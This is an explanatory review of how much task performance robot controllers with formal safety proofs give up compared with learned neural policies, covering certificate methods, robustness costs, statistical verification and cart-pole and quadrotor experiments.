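# The performance cost of verified controllers compared with direct learned control

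## What counts as a verified controller, and how its performance cost is measured

A controller is the program that decides, many times a second, what a robot's motors do next. A verified controller comes with a proof that the controlled machine meets a written specification, such as staying within stated limits, on a stated mathematical model. Engineers can sometimes prove this before the robot moves if they derive the controller from equations that describe the machine. A learned policy is a neural network that maps observations to actions. Engineers train it in simulation until it does the task well, then test it and put it into service without a proof. Learned policies have beaten human pilots at drone racing, and many roboticists assume they outperform the alternatives. Few researchers have directly studied how much of that advantage comes from skipping the proof.

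### Acting in the loop, or handing over a controller

The performance difference between verified controllers and direct learned control matters to anyone deciding how a capable AI system should run a machine. The AI can control the machine directly, reading sensors and issuing commands for as long as the machine operates, or it can produce a controller that somebody checks once and that then runs without the AI.

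In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots to eight coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) and let each agent choose between sending commands itself, writing a program to send them, and training a policy. The agents mostly sent commands themselves when the simulation paused to let them think, and mostly wrote programs when it kept running or when they had full access to the simulator. The agents' slowness is probably part of the reason. On 54 tasks run both with and without pauses, the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23 with pauses and 17 without. In a simulated soccer task without full simulator access, only trained policies won.

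None of this requires a proof. The benchmark's "verifier" is a grader that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The controllers in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) did not require a proof either. A language model wrote Python programs for three tasks from ten demonstrations each and revised them over at most ten rounds of trial runs. The frozen programs then ran with no further calls to the model. This is the hand-over arrangement without the check. Even so, a written program has the advantage, noted in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), that people can read and edit it before it runs.

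Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general scheme for putting the check back in. They split the job into three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

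The guarantee may cover the AI system or only its output. Covering only the output is attractive for robots because the proof has to cover only the controller, not the large model that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest letting a powerful AI search for the proof, while people trust only the specification and a proof checker of perhaps a few hundred lines. An operating system can record which proofs it has checked, so each program needs checking only once. Ammann proposes the same division of work in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme.

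Some skills suit this treatment better than others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but cannot write down the image processing by which she recognises her mother. Balancing and steering can usually be programmed in the same way as the rocket algorithm, but much of what a robot does with a camera cannot.

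### One small robot

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, ran tests on a cart that moves along a short rail with a pole hinged on top. The pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The action is a push along the rail of less than 10 newtons. Fifty times a second, the controller reads the state and chooses a push. This is feedback control, because each push changes the state that the controller reads next. The rule that turns states into pushes is the policy. The specification requires the cart to stay within 0.35 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of upright, with caps on both speeds.

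Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. A simulator runs the cart many thousands of times, a reward function scores each run, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score. Running off the rail lowers the score but is not forbidden. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) calls this a soft constraint, as distinct from a probabilistic constraint, which must hold with a set probability, and a hard constraint, which must always hold. According to another survey, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning uses soft constraints, whose main advantage is that they need no explicit model of the machine. Developers often add domain randomisation, training on many simulated carts with different masses and frictions so that the policy tolerates errors in the simulator.

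Model predictive control (MPC), by contrast, relies on a model. Every fiftieth of a second it computes the best sequence of pushes for the next short period, applies the first push, and starts again from the new state. The calculation includes the ends of the rail as constraints, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the system stays within them, since the model may be wrong or no plan may satisfy the constraints. Robust versions of MPC handle model error by planning with tighter limits, while a second controller keeps the true state in a "tube" around the plan. The proof then covers every disturbance up to an assumed size.

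Proofs about feedback loops usually rest on a certificate, a function that turns a claim about all future motions into an inequality about single states. The classic kind is the Lyapunov function. It assigns every state a number V that is zero at the target (cart in position, pole upright) and positive elsewhere. If each step of the loop lowers V, the state behaves like a marble rolling down a bowl and cannot climb out. For their simplest controller, which makes the push a weighted sum of the four state numbers, Curcio and colleagues used V(s) = sᵀPs, with s the state and P a matrix. If one step takes s to Ās, then V changes by

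sᵀ(ĀᵀPĀ − P)s

and the whole question becomes whether the matrix in brackets is negative definite, which a standard optimiser can settle. The states with sᵀPs ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. The optimiser also chooses P so that this ellipsoid lies inside the limits and never calls for too strong a push, and from then on any start inside the ellipsoid stays inside. The set of starting states for which such a guarantee holds is the certified region.

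A barrier function does a similar job for safety alone. It is at least zero at every allowed starting state, negative at every forbidden state, and rising wherever it equals zero, so no motion from an allowed start can reach a forbidden state. A safety filter uses such a function while the robot runs. If a learned policy outputs a force of 8 newtons towards the end of the rail, but anything above 3 would leave no room to brake, the filter reduces the force to 3. It leaves harmless commands unchanged. The proof then covers safety but not whether the cart reaches its target. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists what filters of this strict kind need: an accurate model, an optimisation problem that has a solution at every step, and some tolerance for conservatism, meaning the exclusion of safe behaviour that the method cannot prove safe.

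### Four levels of assurance

The terms hard, probabilistic and soft describe what a developer promises. Controllers also fall into roughly four levels according to the evidence that backs the promise.

| Level | What stands behind the claim | Typical controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-checked proof | A solver or proof assistant checks the certificate's conditions for every state in a region, on the stated model | Small neural networks and hand-written laws for machines with few state variables |
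| Design-time proof | A proof on simplified dynamics, done when the controller was designed | Linear feedback with a quadratic Lyapunov function, geometric drone controllers, robust MPC |
| Statistical verification | A bound on the probability of failure, at a stated confidence, from sampled simulations | Neural policies whose training ends with a formal sampling test |
| Testing only | Trial runs | Most reinforcement-learning and imitation policies, hand-tuned controllers, most MPC in practice, AI-written programs |

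Only a tool-checked or design-time proof makes a verified controller in the strict sense.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used tool checks whether some quantity F, such as the drop in V over one step, is positive for every state in a box. The tool encloses each nonlinear piece of the formula between straight lines, then uses these to build a linear function that never exceeds F in the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box takes almost no time to compute. If that minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box. If it isn't, the tool splits the box and repeats the check on the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. The result is verified, falsified or unknown.

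Such proofs allow a small tolerance at the target, where V cannot decrease any further. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists other common shortcuts: leaving out a neighbourhood of the target, replacing sines and exponentials with polynomials, and accepting answers from solvers that are correct only to within a numerical tolerance. Its system first tests each candidate on sampled states, without treating a pass as a guarantee, and sends the hard cases to Lean, a proof assistant that checks exact theorems.

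A neural network can reach this top level. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) proves that networks trained to imitate an MPC expert keep simplified models of a cart, a car and an aircraft safe over a fixed time. But network size is a limitation. The controllers in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) have 177 parameters each, while a typical drone policy, with three layers of 256 units, has over 100,000.

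The weak point of a design-time proof is the model. Curcio and colleagues split the dynamics of their cart into a linear part and a remainder that holds everything else (nonlinearity, model error, disturbances), and the proof for the weighted-sum controller ignores the remainder. Linear models of a pendulum usually replace sin θ with θ, which makes little difference near upright but overstates the pull of gravity by about 12% at the 0.8-radian limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to quantify the effect of this sort of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 20-second run of the cart is 1,000 steps, so this bound is about 99% if ε is one in 100,000 and 37% if ε is one in 1,000.

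Statistical verification uses sampling instead of a proof. Each run simulates the cart from a random start with random disturbances and records whether it broke a limit. If the true failure probability were above ε, the chance of N clean runs in a row would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. So 459 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 99% confidence, and ruling out one in a million takes about 4.6 million. The method works for networks of any size, which appeals to people who train large policies. But the bound applies only to the simulator, over a finite time, with starts drawn from the chosen distribution. Curcio and colleagues set both the failure rate and the chance of wrongly passing a policy at 1%, and when a policy fails they retrain it and restart the sampling. Each retry gives a bad policy another chance of up to 1% to pass, so after many rounds the confidence is somewhat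 lower than 99%.

The order of the four levels is therefore only a rough guide to real safety. A controller with a correct safety proof on a crude model can be less safe on a real robot than one checked by sampling in a good simulator.

### "Classical" does not mean verified

Many papers compare learned policies with "classical" or "model-based" control, but the difference in performance usually doesn't measure how much is lost by requiring a guarantee. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve earlier papers on making drones follow a path, and its comparison does not involve proofs. Its table records whether each controller was tuned for the task's objective, had data from the right kind of trajectory, and had information about the path ahead. The learned controllers often had advantages in these areas that the classical ones lacked. Two of the papers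 used a controller from the stock firmware of a commercial drone as their baseline.

The strongest classical controller in that literature is the geometric controller, which computes thrust and tilt from the equations of a rigid body. Its convergence proof assumes that the motors deliver exactly the forces the controller commands, but real motors lag and saturate. It therefore counts as verified by a design-time proof at best, and arguably only as tested once someone tunes its gains on hardware without rechecking the proof's conditions. When it loses to a learned policy in very agile manoeuvres, Kunapuli and colleagues suspect the cause is its layered structure, in which one loop chooses a tilt and another tracks it. If so, the performance loss comes from the design and would occur with or without a proof.

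Strictly defined, the performance gap is the difference in measured task performance between a verified controller and a learned policy on the same machine and task. Few studies measure it this way.

### What the measures hide

Except for the size of the certified region, the usual measures all come from actual runs. A hundred runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 3%, so these measures barely reflect the benefit of a proof. Each also has limitations of its own.

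- Lap time, or time to complete a course, leaves out crashes unless the researchers count them separately, and it ignores how close the robot came to one. Of the two sampled-and-tested networks that Curcio and colleagues flew on a real quadrotor, the faster one strayed further from its course.

- Success rate depends on how hard the experimenter makes the task. Kunapuli and colleagues had simulated drones catch a thrown ball. With about two seconds to reach it, the geometric controller caught 97% and the best learned policy 99%. With 0.79 seconds, the geometric controller caught 30% and the best learned policy, a different one this time, 72%. Either pair would make a respectable headline. In verification papers the phrase can also mean something quite different: in the study with 177-parameter controllers, it is the share of training runs whose starting region the solver managed to certify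 in time.

- Tracking error is the distance between the robot and its intended path, generally as a root-mean-square over the run. In Kunapuli and colleagues' quadrotor test the learned policy had the lower average (0.119 metres against 0.158), because it recovered faster from a bad start. The geometric controller's error then shrank to zero, while the learned policy kept a small permanent offset. A longer run or a gentler start would favour the geometric controller.

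- Settling time is how long the robot takes to come to rest near its target, and it depends on where the experimenter draws the line for "near". With the cart 0.28 metres off centre, Curcio and colleagues' linear controller needed 967 steps to settle. With a strong fan blowing on the cart it needed 118. Wind doesn't make a controller eight times better, so this measure is probably reacting to small wobbles around the threshold.

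- Volume of the certified region compares guarantees directly, but it exaggerates in high dimensions. Curcio and colleagues report statistically verified regions 6.14 times larger than the proved one for the cart and 224 times larger for the quadrotor. The cart has four state variables and the quadrotor twelve, and in both cases the growth works out at a factor of about 1.57 per axis. Volume also reflects the proof method as much as the controller. On a textbook oscillator whose true region of safe return mathematicians know exactly, *SCORE* (2026) reports that one method certified 95% of it and another 37%. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a neural controller that levitates an iron ball recovers from more starting states than its proof covers.

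- Throughput, the number of parts or parcels a robot handles in an hour, is closest to what a factory pays for. It folds speed, failed grasps and stoppages into one figure. A slow arm that never stops can match a fast one that needs a person to clear its jams, and the figure alone doesn't reveal which arm produced it.

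## Why a guarantee can lower performance

A verified controller has to satisfy conditions that a learned policy can ignore, and each condition narrows the choice of controllers. The best controller in a small set is never better than the best one in a larger set that contains it. This makes it possible to follow the best achievable performance down as the set shrinks and see where the loss occurs. Write J for performance on the true machine, with higher values better:

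- J₀ is the best that any controller achieves.
- J₁ is the best among controllers that really meet the specification on the true machine.
- J₂ is the best among those that meet it for every model in the uncertainty set, the range of machines that the proof allows for because nobody knows the true one exactly.
- J₃ is the best among those whose proof the chosen method can express.
- J₄ is the performance of the controller that the tool actually finds.

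The total loss, J₀ − J₄, has four parts. The specification loss (J₀ − J₁) is the performance lost by following the rule, even with perfect knowledge. The uncertainty loss (J₁ − J₂) is the performance lost by covering machines other than the real one. The proof-class loss (J₂ − J₃) arises because the method cannot certify some good controllers, and the search loss (J₃ − J₄) arises because the tool misses some certifiable ones. Better synthesis and verification tools can shrink only the proof-class and search losses. Measuring the machine more accurately reduces the uncertainty loss, but the specification loss remains unless the specification is relaxed.

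### A robot that has to stop in time

Suppose a wheeled robot has a top speed of 10 m/s and sensors that see d = 5 metres ahead. The specification requires it to be able to stop within that distance. At speed v it covers v·t metres during its reaction time t, and then v²/(2a) metres while braking at a metres per second squared. The specification is therefore

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

and the highest speed that satisfies it is a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t). The real robot has a = 8 and t = 0.05 seconds. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one.

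| Added assumption | Speed limit (m/s) | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| None: the robot drives at top speed | 10.00 | |
| It must stop within 5 m, with its real brakes and reaction time | 8.55 | Specification |
| The brakes may manage only a = 5 | 6.83 | Uncertainty |
| The reaction may take 0.1 s | 6.59 | Uncertainty |
| The computed set of reachable positions extends 0.5 m too far | 6.23 | Proof class |
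| The tool tries limits only in steps of 0.5 m/s | 6.00 | Search |

The verified robot is 4 m/s slower than its motors allow, and perfect verification tools would recover only 0.59 m/s of that. Testing the brakes would help more. If engineers could show that the braking deceleration a never falls below 7 m/s², the speed limit in the fifth row would rise from 6.23 to 7.27 m/s. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should be common for moving robots, because the speed limit grows roughly with the square root of the braking force assumed in the proof.

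The uncertainty loss also provides protection when the model is wrong. The split assumes that the true machine lies inside the uncertainty set. If a designer trusts a = 8 and a wet floor halves it, a robot travelling at the "proved" limit of 8.55 m/s needs 9.6 metres to stop and may hit an obstacle it was supposed to avoid.

### Guarding against the unknown

Robust optimisation underlies the third and fourth rows. It chooses the plan that performs best while satisfying its constraints for every value in the uncertainty set, so the worst values limit performance. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called the resulting loss the price of robustness in their 2004 paper of that name. They studied linear programmes, which are optimisation problems whose goal and constraints are weighted sums, and allowed each weight to vary within an interval. Guarding against every weight taking its worst value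 at once lowers performance considerably and is usually unnecessary. Bertsimas and Sim let the designer set a budget Γ, the number of weights in a constraint that the plan must tolerate at their worst values together. If a constraint has n uncertain weights with independent, symmetric errors, it then fails with probability at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). With 100 weights and a budget of 30, this bound is about 1%.

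The stopping robot would gain little from such a budget. If the designer assumes that the brakes or the reaction time may be bad, but never both, the limit rises only from 6.59 to 6.83, because weak brakes cause most of the loss. A budget helps when there are many errors of similar size that are unlikely to all reach their worst values at once. It also replaces a guarantee for every machine in the set with a statement about probability.

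Linear control, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, has more exact results. The standard controller minimises the average of squared error and squared effort under random noise. John Doyle showed in 1978 that this controller can be extremely fragile when its model is slightly wrong and it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The usual remedy, H∞ control, optimises against the worst disturbance instead and tends to be overcautious.

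In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied controllers designed for a disturbance with a random part and an adversarial part, which pushes in the worst direction with limited average power. They then removed the adversary and measured how much worse the cautious controller did than the standard one, so the performance loss comes entirely from guarding against uncertainty. A smaller value of the parameter γ makes the controller more cautious. For a fixed system, the upper and lower bounds on the loss both fall as 1/γ⁴, so doubling γ cuts the loss roughly sixteenfold once γ is well above its minimum.

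The performance loss also depends on the machine. Its upper bound is small if the actuators can easily push the state in every direction, and its lower bound is large if disturbances build up strongly in the loop that the standard controller creates. Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-variable system in which the command changes a velocity and the velocity changes a position. The gap between the cautious and standard controllers widened as they weakened the link between velocity and position.

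They also simulated the pitch and speed control of a Boeing 747. The cautious controller did nearly as well as the standard one under purely random noise, and it beat all three alternatives when the average disturbance drifted slowly. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the analysis to controllers that use measurements instead of the full state, and gives explicit bounds for several special cases.

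If these results carry over to nonlinear robots, an arm with a motor at every joint should lose less performance to robustness than a cart-pole, which has one motor for two moving parts, and the arm's loss should be small. This is an extrapolation, since none of the theorems covers contact, saturating motors or a policy that uses camera images.

### What a method cannot express

The stopping robot also shows how the shape of a certificate reduces speed. If we ignore reaction time, a robot moving at speed v, with full braking at a = 8 m/s², can stop before an obstacle at distance x exactly when x ≥ v²/(2a). The edge of this safe set is a parabola, which allows a speed of 8.94 m/s at 5 metres.

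Now suppose the method can express only barrier functions of the form x − kv, together with a cap on speed, so the edge is a straight line. Under full braking, x − kv changes at a rate of ka − v, so the barrier condition holds only for speeds up to ka. At 5 metres, the best choice of k allows a speed of √(5a), or 6.32 m/s, which is 29% lower than before with the same robot, brakes and specification. An edge made of two straight pieces allows 7.30 m/s, and one made of ten pieces allows 8.53 m/s.

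Quadratic Lyapunov functions have a similar weakness, which grows with the number of state variables. Their certified regions are ellipsoids. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills 31% of it in four dimensions, but only 0.03% in the twelve dimensions of a quadrotor's state. A quadratic certificate could not cover more than that share even if every state within the limits were safe. It leaves out the corners, where several variables are near their limits at once. Many corner states are dangerous, but a robot in an aggressive manoeuvre may need to pass through the safe ones.

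Very little of this loss is inherent in barrier certificates. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proved that a certificate exists for every system that stays safe even if its rate of change is wrong by up to some small ε at every moment, provided that the safe region is bounded and the starting states do not touch the forbidden ones. Some safe systems without this margin have no certificate, but this matters little in practice because a controller that is safe under every model in a realistic uncertainty set normally has the margin already. The proof-class loss therefore comes mainly from restricting certificates to functions that a computer can search. Ratschan's construction does not remove this restriction, because it starts from the set of all states that the disturbed system can reach, which barrier functions are supposed to spare engineers from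 computing.

Polynomials are the most popular restricted class. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, give a small system that defeats them:

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y

Every motion of this system ends at the origin, but x can grow enormously on the way. From x = 1 and y = 10, y takes 2.3 seconds to fall to 1, by which time x is about 810. More generally, from x = 1 and y = k, x is e^(k−1)/k when y reaches 1. A Lyapunov function must be lower at this later point than at the start. A polynomial's value at the start grows only like a power of k, while its value at the later point grows exponentially, so no polynomial can meet this condition for large k. The function log(1 + x²) + y² works because the logarithm turns the exponential growth into roughly linear growth. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio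 of polynomials works for this system either.

The trouble arises far from the target, where few robots operate. Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a theorem by Matthew Peet that polynomials suffice on a bounded region if the system approaches its target exponentially fast. They also conjectured that polynomials always suffice for stable homogeneous systems, those whose terms all have the same degree. In July 2026 Liu and Fitzsimmons, in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system in two variables, and checked the main result in Lean. No polynomial of any degree certifies their system. The following ratio of polynomials does:

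(x² + y²) · ((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵

A tool limited to polynomials could not certify this system however long it ran, but one that also allowed ratios of polynomials could remove the performance loss completely.

Combining two guarantees can be harder than proving either one. Suppose that a robot must reach a target and avoid a pillar. A control barrier function ensures that every allowed state has a command that satisfies a condition for avoiding the pillar, and a control Lyapunov function does the same for progress towards the target. The two functions are strictly compatible if, at every allowed state except the target, a single command satisfies both conditions with room to spare. Mestres and Cortés (2024) explain in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* that no such pair can be strictly compatible when the forbidden set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar.

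A robot starting behind the pillar goes round the left side from some positions and round the right from others, so a smooth control rule must leave it stuck somewhere in between. A planner that picks a side and commits to it avoids this problem, but its commands jump as the starting position crosses the dividing line. Proof methods that require smooth control rule out such a planner, so here a restriction made for mathematical convenience lowers task success.

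### What a tool fails to find

Reachability analysis proves safety by computing every state the machine could be in after each step and checking that none is forbidden. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so tools enclose it in a simpler one. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the tool puts a box around the possible next states and repeats the calculation from the whole box, including any extra states it contains.

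The error can build up quickly. Suppose a system has two state variables and its state rotates by 45 degrees per step, as a gently swinging frictionless pendulum does in suitable units. A square of starting states becomes a diamond after one step, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. If the tool draws a new box around the previous one at every step, the box after eight steps is 16 times as wide as the true set, which has returned to the original square. If the tool first splits the square into 100 small squares and follows each one separately, the combined result is only 2.5 times as wide as the true set. Splitting improves precision but takes more computing time, which rises steeply with the number of state variables. Ten pieces per axis means 100 boxes for this system and a trillion for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The boundary between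 proof-class loss and search loss therefore depends on how much computing power is available to the engineer.

Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on how the engineer writes the formula. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example from contraction theory, which is used to prove that neighbouring motions of a system converge. In the simplest case, the proof requires that 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)) is never positive. Here c is 0.5, Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through each operation, puts this expression between −5 and 0, so the proof succeeds. If the engineer multiplies out the brackets first, the same arithmetic gives −5.75 to 1.5 for the same system, and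 the proof fails. Θ appears more times in the multiplied-out version, and the arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate quantity, so Θ can be 1 in one term and 0.5 in another.

The usual search for polynomial Lyapunov functions can also miss one that exists. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is computationally hard, so tools look for one that can be written as a sum of squares, which standard optimisers find efficiently. Ahmadi and Parrilo constructed a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree which this search cannot find. For homogeneous systems and most systems with two variables, the search always succeeds at a high enough degree if a polynomial Lyapunov function exists.

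Deciding whether a cubic system is stable is NP-hard, as is deciding whether a stabilising controller exists. Unless P equals NP, no tool will be both fast and complete on every problem. These results concern the worst cases, so tools could still get much better at handling the systems that engineers build.

### When the guarantee costs nothing

None of these results makes a loss inevitable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal safety filter need not lower long-run performance below that of the best policy that never fails. The filter changes an action only if the action could take the machine out of the safe set, which is the largest set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. If a learning algorithm trains with the filter in place and finds the best policy under it, the policy and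 filter together match the best safe policy in the long run. The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that the machine does not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. It removes the proof-class and search losses but leaves the other two, because the comparison is with the best *safe* policy for the same model.

Perfect filters are rare, and Oh and colleagues note that exact numerical methods for finding the largest safe set do not scale beyond six continuous state variables. They therefore trained neural approximations for their experiments, in which a simulated two-wheeled car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast round a circle inside a square wall. One filter relied directly on a network's estimate of safety and reduced violations without eliminating them. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed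 the action only if the car could then reach a safe stop. It recorded no violations in five training runs per task. Policies trained with either filter matched or beat the two unfiltered methods on final task score, and the stricter filter gave the highest score on the circle task. Oh and colleagues suggest that filtering concentrated the training data on useful driving instead of crashes. However, the filter made its predictions with the same simulator in which the car was driving, so no performance was lost to uncertainty about how the car would behave.

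Performance also seems to depend on whether the policy is trained with the filter in place. Oh et al. cite earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing forbidden actions, and the machine oscillated as the filter overrode them.

The specification loss is zero whenever the best controller would have met the specification anyway. From its top speed of 10 m/s, the stopping robot needs 6.75 metres to stop with its real brakes and reaction time, and 11.5 metres under all the pessimistic assumptions in the table. If its sensors see 12 metres ahead, the verified speed limit is above its top speed, so the guarantee doesn't slow it down. If they see between 6.75 and 11.5 metres ahead, the specification causes no loss, and only the pessimistic assumptions reduce its speed. The same robot with the same proof can therefore show a large loss in a cluttered warehouse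 and none on an open road.

A comparison with a learned policy adds another complication, because the learned policy does not reach J₀ either. If its performance is J_L, its advantage over the verified controller is

J_L − J₄ = (J₀ − J₄) − (J₀ − J_L)

The performance cost of a verified controller compared with direct learned control is the total loss from verification minus the learned policy's own shortfall, and it can be negative. If training produces a policy that drives the stopping robot at 5.5 m/s, the verified controller is 0.5 m/s faster.

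Learned policies fall short of the best possible performance partly because training is imperfect and partly for the same reasons that verified controllers do. A penalty for crashing is a soft version of the specification. Domain randomisation trains a policy to cope with both weak and strong brakes, so it gives up some speed on a robot with strong brakes. But training usually maximises an average over the simulated machines, so a policy can score well by driving fast and crashing the few machines with the worst brakes. A proof covering every machine would not hold for such a policy. To isolate the proof's effect on performance, an experimenter would have to give both controllers the same specification and the same range of machines, so that only the guarantee differs.

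## Experiments that change the guarantee and keep the task

Curcio and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to changing only the guarantee. They used the cart-pole described earlier and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The drone has twelve state variables (position, orientation and the rates of change of both), and its controller sets the thrust of each rotor fifty times a second. The specification limits the drone's position, speed, tilt and rate of turning.

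The controllers carried different levels of assurance:

- The linear controller is the weighted-sum controller described earlier. It has a proved ellipsoid of safe starting states, but only on a linear model.
- The sampled networks are neural policies that passed statistical verification in a nonlinear simulator. One version also trained with random errors in its sensors and motors.
- The unchecked policies come from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One is plain SAC. The others add a reward based on a Lyapunov function, a penalty that adapts to broken limits, or the linear controller as a base for the network to correct. All four trained with domain randomisation.

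Training for the sampled networks starts from the linear controller's ellipsoid and goes through a loop:

1. The program draws starting states from the region and keeps a representative few as training scenarios.
2. It makes mirrored pairs of copies of the network, adding small random changes to the parameters of one copy and subtracting them from the other. It runs every copy on the hardest scenarios and moves the network towards the better copy of each pair. This is an evolution strategy, and it needs only a final score for each run.
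3. Once the network handles all its scenarios, the program tests it on fresh random ones. Any failures join the training scenarios, and training resumes.
4. If the network passes, the program lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid and starts again. If no network passes on the longer axis, that axis stays at its last successful length.

The final regions, mentioned earlier, have 6.14 times the volume of the starting ellipsoid for the cart and 224 times for the drone, or about 1.57 times the length per axis on both machines. They aren't fully comparable with the starting ellipsoids, because the linear controller's proof allows no exceptions, while the sampled check allows some runs to fail.

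### What a clean sample proves

The number of clean runs N that a statistical check needs depends on ε, the failure rate it must rule out, and δ, the acceptable chance of passing a bad policy:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With both at 1%, this gives the 459 runs mentioned earlier. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of runs to 917, whereas cutting the failure rate ε by the same factor would multiply it by about 100, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) introduced the procedure behind these experiments a month earlier. The procedure is stricter than the formula and needs well over 1,000 clean runs in a row. By the formula, with δ at 1%, 1,000 clean runs would rule out a failure rate above 0.46%.

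American and European guidance for large airliners is much stricter, allowing each kind of catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If a run lasts 20 seconds, as in the cart's hardware trials, a 1% failure rate per run amounts to 1.8 failures an hour, nearly two billion times the airliner figure. Showing by simulation alone, at 99% confidence, that a controller fails at most once per billion hours would take 4.6 billion simulated hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years. A thousand processors, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would need about five years, and no simulator is likely to be accurate enough for the result to mean much.

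The policy's true failure rate may be far below the 1% bound. But for a machine that can kill people, sampling on this scale is closer to a screening test than to a safety case.

### Failure rates in simulation

Curcio and colleagues tested the unchecked policies the same way on both the starting ellipsoid and the enlarged region. The table gives the share of runs that broke a limit.

| Controller | Cart, starting region | Cart, enlarged | Drone, starting region | Drone, enlarged |
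|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled networks (both versions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC with Lyapunov reward | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| SAC with adaptive penalty | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

The worst runs differed even more. On the cart's starting region, the plain sampled network's lowest score was 453, while every unchecked policy scored below 12 in its worst run. On this evidence, a guarantee improves at least worst-case performance. But reinforcement learning maximises the average score, and the published comparison covers only worst runs, so the unchecked policies may do as well or better on a typical run.

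The comparison was also uneven. Training the sampled network used up to 1,000 processor cores and took 2.5 hours for the cart and 14 for the drone without noise, or 1.5 and 32 hours with noise. Each unchecked policy took about 4 hours for the cart and 10 for the drone on a single, faster core. An algorithm that penalises broken limits but still breaks them in half its runs was probably badly tuned for the drone. A fairer test would give SAC the same computing budget and feed its failures back into training. That feedback probably explains much of the sampled networks' advantage, because the check supplies hard training examples as well as testing the finished network.

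### On real hardware

Curcio and colleagues tested only the linear controller and the sampled networks on hardware, so those trials compare two kinds of guarantee and include no unverified policy.

On the cart, all three controllers kept the pole up from starting positions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28 metres off centre. Without wind, the linear controller scored 964 to 970 and the noise-trained network 987 to 996. A strong fan lowered the linear controller's score by about five points at most. The controllers differed more in settling time. The noise-trained network settled within 86 steps (1.7 seconds) in every trial, with or without the fan, while the linear controller needed almost all of the 1,000 steps in still air. The network trained without noise scored between the other two but usually took hundreds of steps to settle.

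The drone flew between waypoints in a cage four metres square and 2.5 metres high. In the manufacturer's detailed simulator, the three controllers performed about equally. On the real drone, the linear controller took longer to finish the course, and it failed altogether when the fan was on. The noise-trained network had the lowest average tracking error both with and without the fan.

If the proof had made the linear controller too conservative, the controller would probably have lagged in the manufacturer's simulator too. Curcio and colleagues blame the mismatch between the linear model and the real drone, which is consistent with this. The linear controller also represents verified control poorly, because its proof allows for no disturbance and so the guarantee did not cover the fan. A robust design would have accounted for wind up to some assumed strength and might have kept the drone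 in the air, perhaps at a lower speed.

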